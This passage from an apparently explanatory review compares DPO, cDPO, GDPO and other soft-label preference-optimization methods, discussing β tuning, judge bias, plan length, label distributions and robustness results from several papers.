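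Halving β has the same effect as doubling the margin, because the exponent is the margin divided by β. A developer who wants a sharper policy can therefore keep an accurate margin and lower β. cDPO's peak is in the wrong place because the simulation weights the data distribution heavily, and the peak would still be in the wrong place if the margins came from a perfect reward model.

Two more tests would help check the explanation. If greedy decoding is responsible, cDPO should fall behind by less when the policies sample their responses at random, but every policy in the main comparison used greedy decoding. If cDPO stopped too early, a lower β should improve its writing. The paper reports no such runs for cDPO.

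### How far the comparison can be trusted

PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, generated the responses that the policies were compared against, and judged which responses were better. A policy that matched PaLM 2-L's preferences more closely would therefore score higher even if people saw no improvement. On 861 pairs of plans from PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, the judge agreed with people 81.3% of the time. That is good agreement, but the judge's disagreement with people on the other pairs, almost a fifth of the total, could easily account for a two-point lead.

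Length may be one of those tastes. The paper prints two sample plans from each policy. For a goal about gathering laundry, cDPO wrote three steps, DPO six and GDPO seven. For a goal about an online survey, the counts were six, eight and eleven. In both cases, policies with higher win rates wrote longer plans, and the judge was instructed to look for complete and informative plans. Two examples are weak evidence, but outputs evidently grew during training, because the researchers chose among the last four checkpoints before responses began to exceed the length limit. The win rates are not corrected for length.

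The strength setting β also differed on the plans and the dialogue, where DPO and cDPO used 0.1 and GDPO used 0.3. At 0.3, a label of 0.67 gives the same loss as DPO with a hard label at 0.1. Clearer pairs start with larger updates than in DPO and closer pairs with smaller ones, so GDPO partly concentrates training on clear pairs. Furuta and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.5 on Plasma Plan, and DPO did best at 0.1 and GDPO at 0.3. The comparison between these two is therefore reasonably fair, although DPO's best value was the lowest one tried. On the Reddit summaries both used 0.5 and GDPO still led by 2.4 points, so the difference in β can't explain all of its advantage. cDPO had no comparable search, and it would need one most, because β sets the log-ratio at which training on a pair stops. At β = 0.02, a label of 0.62 would allow a log-ratio of 24, compared with 4.9 at 0.1.

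The researchers trained one policy per setting, so the win rates don't show how much a repeat run would differ.

The advantage of soft labels depends on having moderate labels, and the standard data sets have few. When PaLM 2-L labeled the original pairs of Reddit summaries and helpful replies, most labels fell between 0.95 and 1 or between 0.50 and 0.55. Harmless dialogue had more labels in between. The prompts probably explain much of this pattern. For summaries and helpful replies, the model wrote out its reasoning before judging, so the average label over the two orders of each pair would usually be close to 1 if its verdicts agreed and close to 0.5 if they conflicted. For harmless dialogue, it answered without writing out its reasoning first.

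With labels like these, soft labels mostly mark the pairs on which the judge contradicted itself. Thresholding gives these pairs full weight and a nearly arbitrary label, whereas GDPO gives them almost no weight. Discarding them before ordinary DPO might have much the same effect as GDPO.

When the policies were trained on the original pairs and judged against PaLM 2-L's responses, GDPO's lead over DPO shrank to between 1.4 and 1.8 points, and cDPO scored within about a point of DPO in either direction. Against GPT-4's summaries, DPO beat GDPO 6.7% to 6.4%.

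### Why soft targets can still suit reward models

cDPO's poor results don't contradict the gains that Liu and colleagues found when they trained reward models on soft labels. A reward model only has to score responses, and on that task cDPO was also the best of the three.

The KL penalty in the later reinforcement learning determines how far the policy moves toward the response favored by the margin. The best policy's log-ratio is the margin divided by the penalty weight, so a margin of 0.49 gives 490 with the weight of 0.001 used in Constitutional AI. The same formula applies to cDPO, but its typical β of 0.1 is a hundred times larger, so the same label gives a log-ratio of 4.9.

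Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, tested soft labels both for training reward models and for training the policy directly. They started from UltraFeedback, a data set in which GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10, and turned the gap m between two ratings into a label of σ(γm), where γ controls how quickly the label approaches 1 as the gap grows. For a gap of 2, the label is 0.73 if γ is 0.5 and 0.98 if γ is 2.

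Training reward models on these targets raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 63.6% to 65.7% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 73.3% to 74.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of n responses. Quality peaked at 64 responses with the reward models trained on hard labels, dipping slightly at 256 for the smaller model, but kept improving with those trained on soft labels, which suggests that the soft-label reward models were harder to exploit.

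Direct training has another weakness that no label format removes. It derives a network's preferences from the same probabilities the network uses to write, and the network may be unable to fit every preference pair. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses worth 1, 2 and 0 points. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. At θ = 0, its average score is 1 point.

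The training data contain 50 comparisons of the first and third responses but only 5 of each other pair. DPO raises θ to 0.40 to fit the common pair, which makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward to 0.895. Setting θ to −0.40 would raise the average reward to about 1.16. When the data contain equal numbers of each pair, DPO improves the average reward.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) combines the two approaches by training a reward model first and then fitting the policy to its scores. The policy then has finite targets even if the original labels were hard, but it also depends on the reward model. The paper therefore adds a version that optimizes for the worst case across several plausible reward models.

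### Soft targets with a tuned scale

Kim, Seo and colleagues trained the policy directly with the cDPO loss, using a separate target for each pair, and this beat ordinary DPO. The table gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades replies in two-turn conversations. SHP is a set of Reddit replies, for which the difference in users' votes replaces the difference in ratings.

| Model and data | DPO | Soft targets |
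|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains on AI ratings are small for a test with 160 graded replies. The gains on human votes are larger, and they matter more because GPT-4 did not help produce those labels. On SHP, DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 6.84 before preference training to 6.49.

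Tuning probably explains why soft targets did well here and badly for Furuta and colleagues. The stopping point for this loss is γm/β, so raising γ moves the policy further, just as lowering β would. Kim, Seo and colleagues chose γ by accuracy on validation data. Furuta and colleagues used the judge's probabilities unchanged, with a β borrowed from DPO. The studies also used different models, data and tests, so the tuning explanation is an inference.

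Varying the target from pair to pair also seems to matter. When Kim, Seo and colleagues gave every UltraFeedback pair the same softened label, 0.9 or 0.8, the score fell to 7.12, below ordinary DPO. Removing close pairs and training on the rest with hard labels gave scores of 6.93 to 7.07, so the close pairs contained useful information. During a third pass through the data, the DPO policy's margins rose sharply and its score dropped, while the policy trained with soft targets kept improving.

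Uniform softening can still help when the labels are poor. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on labels from a small probe of a language model's internal state. With stronger label smoothing, the policy won or tied 67.2% of comparisons with a policy trained on the original labels, up from 37%. The paper interprets this as a sign that DPO was overfitting to noisy labels.

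### Rival losses and current practice

Nobody seems to have independently repeated the comparison of DPO, cDPO and GDPO, but newer papers test other ways to use graded preferences. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which assumes that the judge's probability may be wrong by a limited amount and trains against the worst case within that range. The method shifts a soft label p by √(ρp(1−p)) in whichever direction increases the loss, where ρ sets how much error to allow.

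With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO shifts a label of 0.62 by 0.15. If the policy favors A, the label drops to 0.47 and pushes the policy toward B. If the policy favors B, the label rises to 0.77 and pushes the policy toward A. These pushes balance at a log-ratio of zero, so DPO-PRO treats the pair as a tie, as it does any pair with a label up to about 0.65. For a hard label, p(1−p) is zero, so the label doesn't shift and the loss is ordinary DPO.

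The results are mixed. On UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and clean labels, ordinary DPO won 43.8% of comparisons and the best DPO-PRO setting won 43.2%. With 60% of the preferences flipped, DPO-PRO won 29.0% and ordinary DPO won 27.0%. But most of the labels then favor the worse response, so a method can score higher by learning less from them.

In a second experiment, the models designed reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal health program. Each pair's soft label came from ten queries. DPO's win rate was 55.0% on clean labels and 45.0% with 30% of preferences flipped, while DPO-PRO's rose from 35.3% to 63.9%. Noise should not nearly double a method's win rate, so these figures probably vary a lot between runs.

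*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) proposes another loss that accepts soft labels. The loss beat standard DPO by 12% to 93% across 12 noisy scenarios, and versions that rank several responses at once did best in 11 of them. The method changes more than the labels, so these results don't show how much the soft labels contributed.

Other proposals change how strongly each pair counts. *MixDPO* (2026) models the strength of preferences, because a single β treats every label as equally confident. GDPO is similar, since it is equivalent to DPO with a separate β for each pair. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the ratings behind each pair, and one of its two methods had a high win rate against every rival with Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trains differently on close pairs and reports a gain of about six percentage points over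 all its baselines with Llama 3 8B. This result is a reason to avoid weights that shrink almost to zero for close pairs, although it isn't a test of GDPO.

Kim, Verma and colleagues note that soft scores are increasingly available to developers who use DPO, but that binary labels are still typical. Apertus 1.5 and LLM-jp-4 use binary labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of DPO with fresh responses during training, uses an evaluation prompt that restricts GPT-5 judges to a single field containing 0 or 1. A developer who collected training labels with a prompt like that would have no probability to use as a target or a weight.
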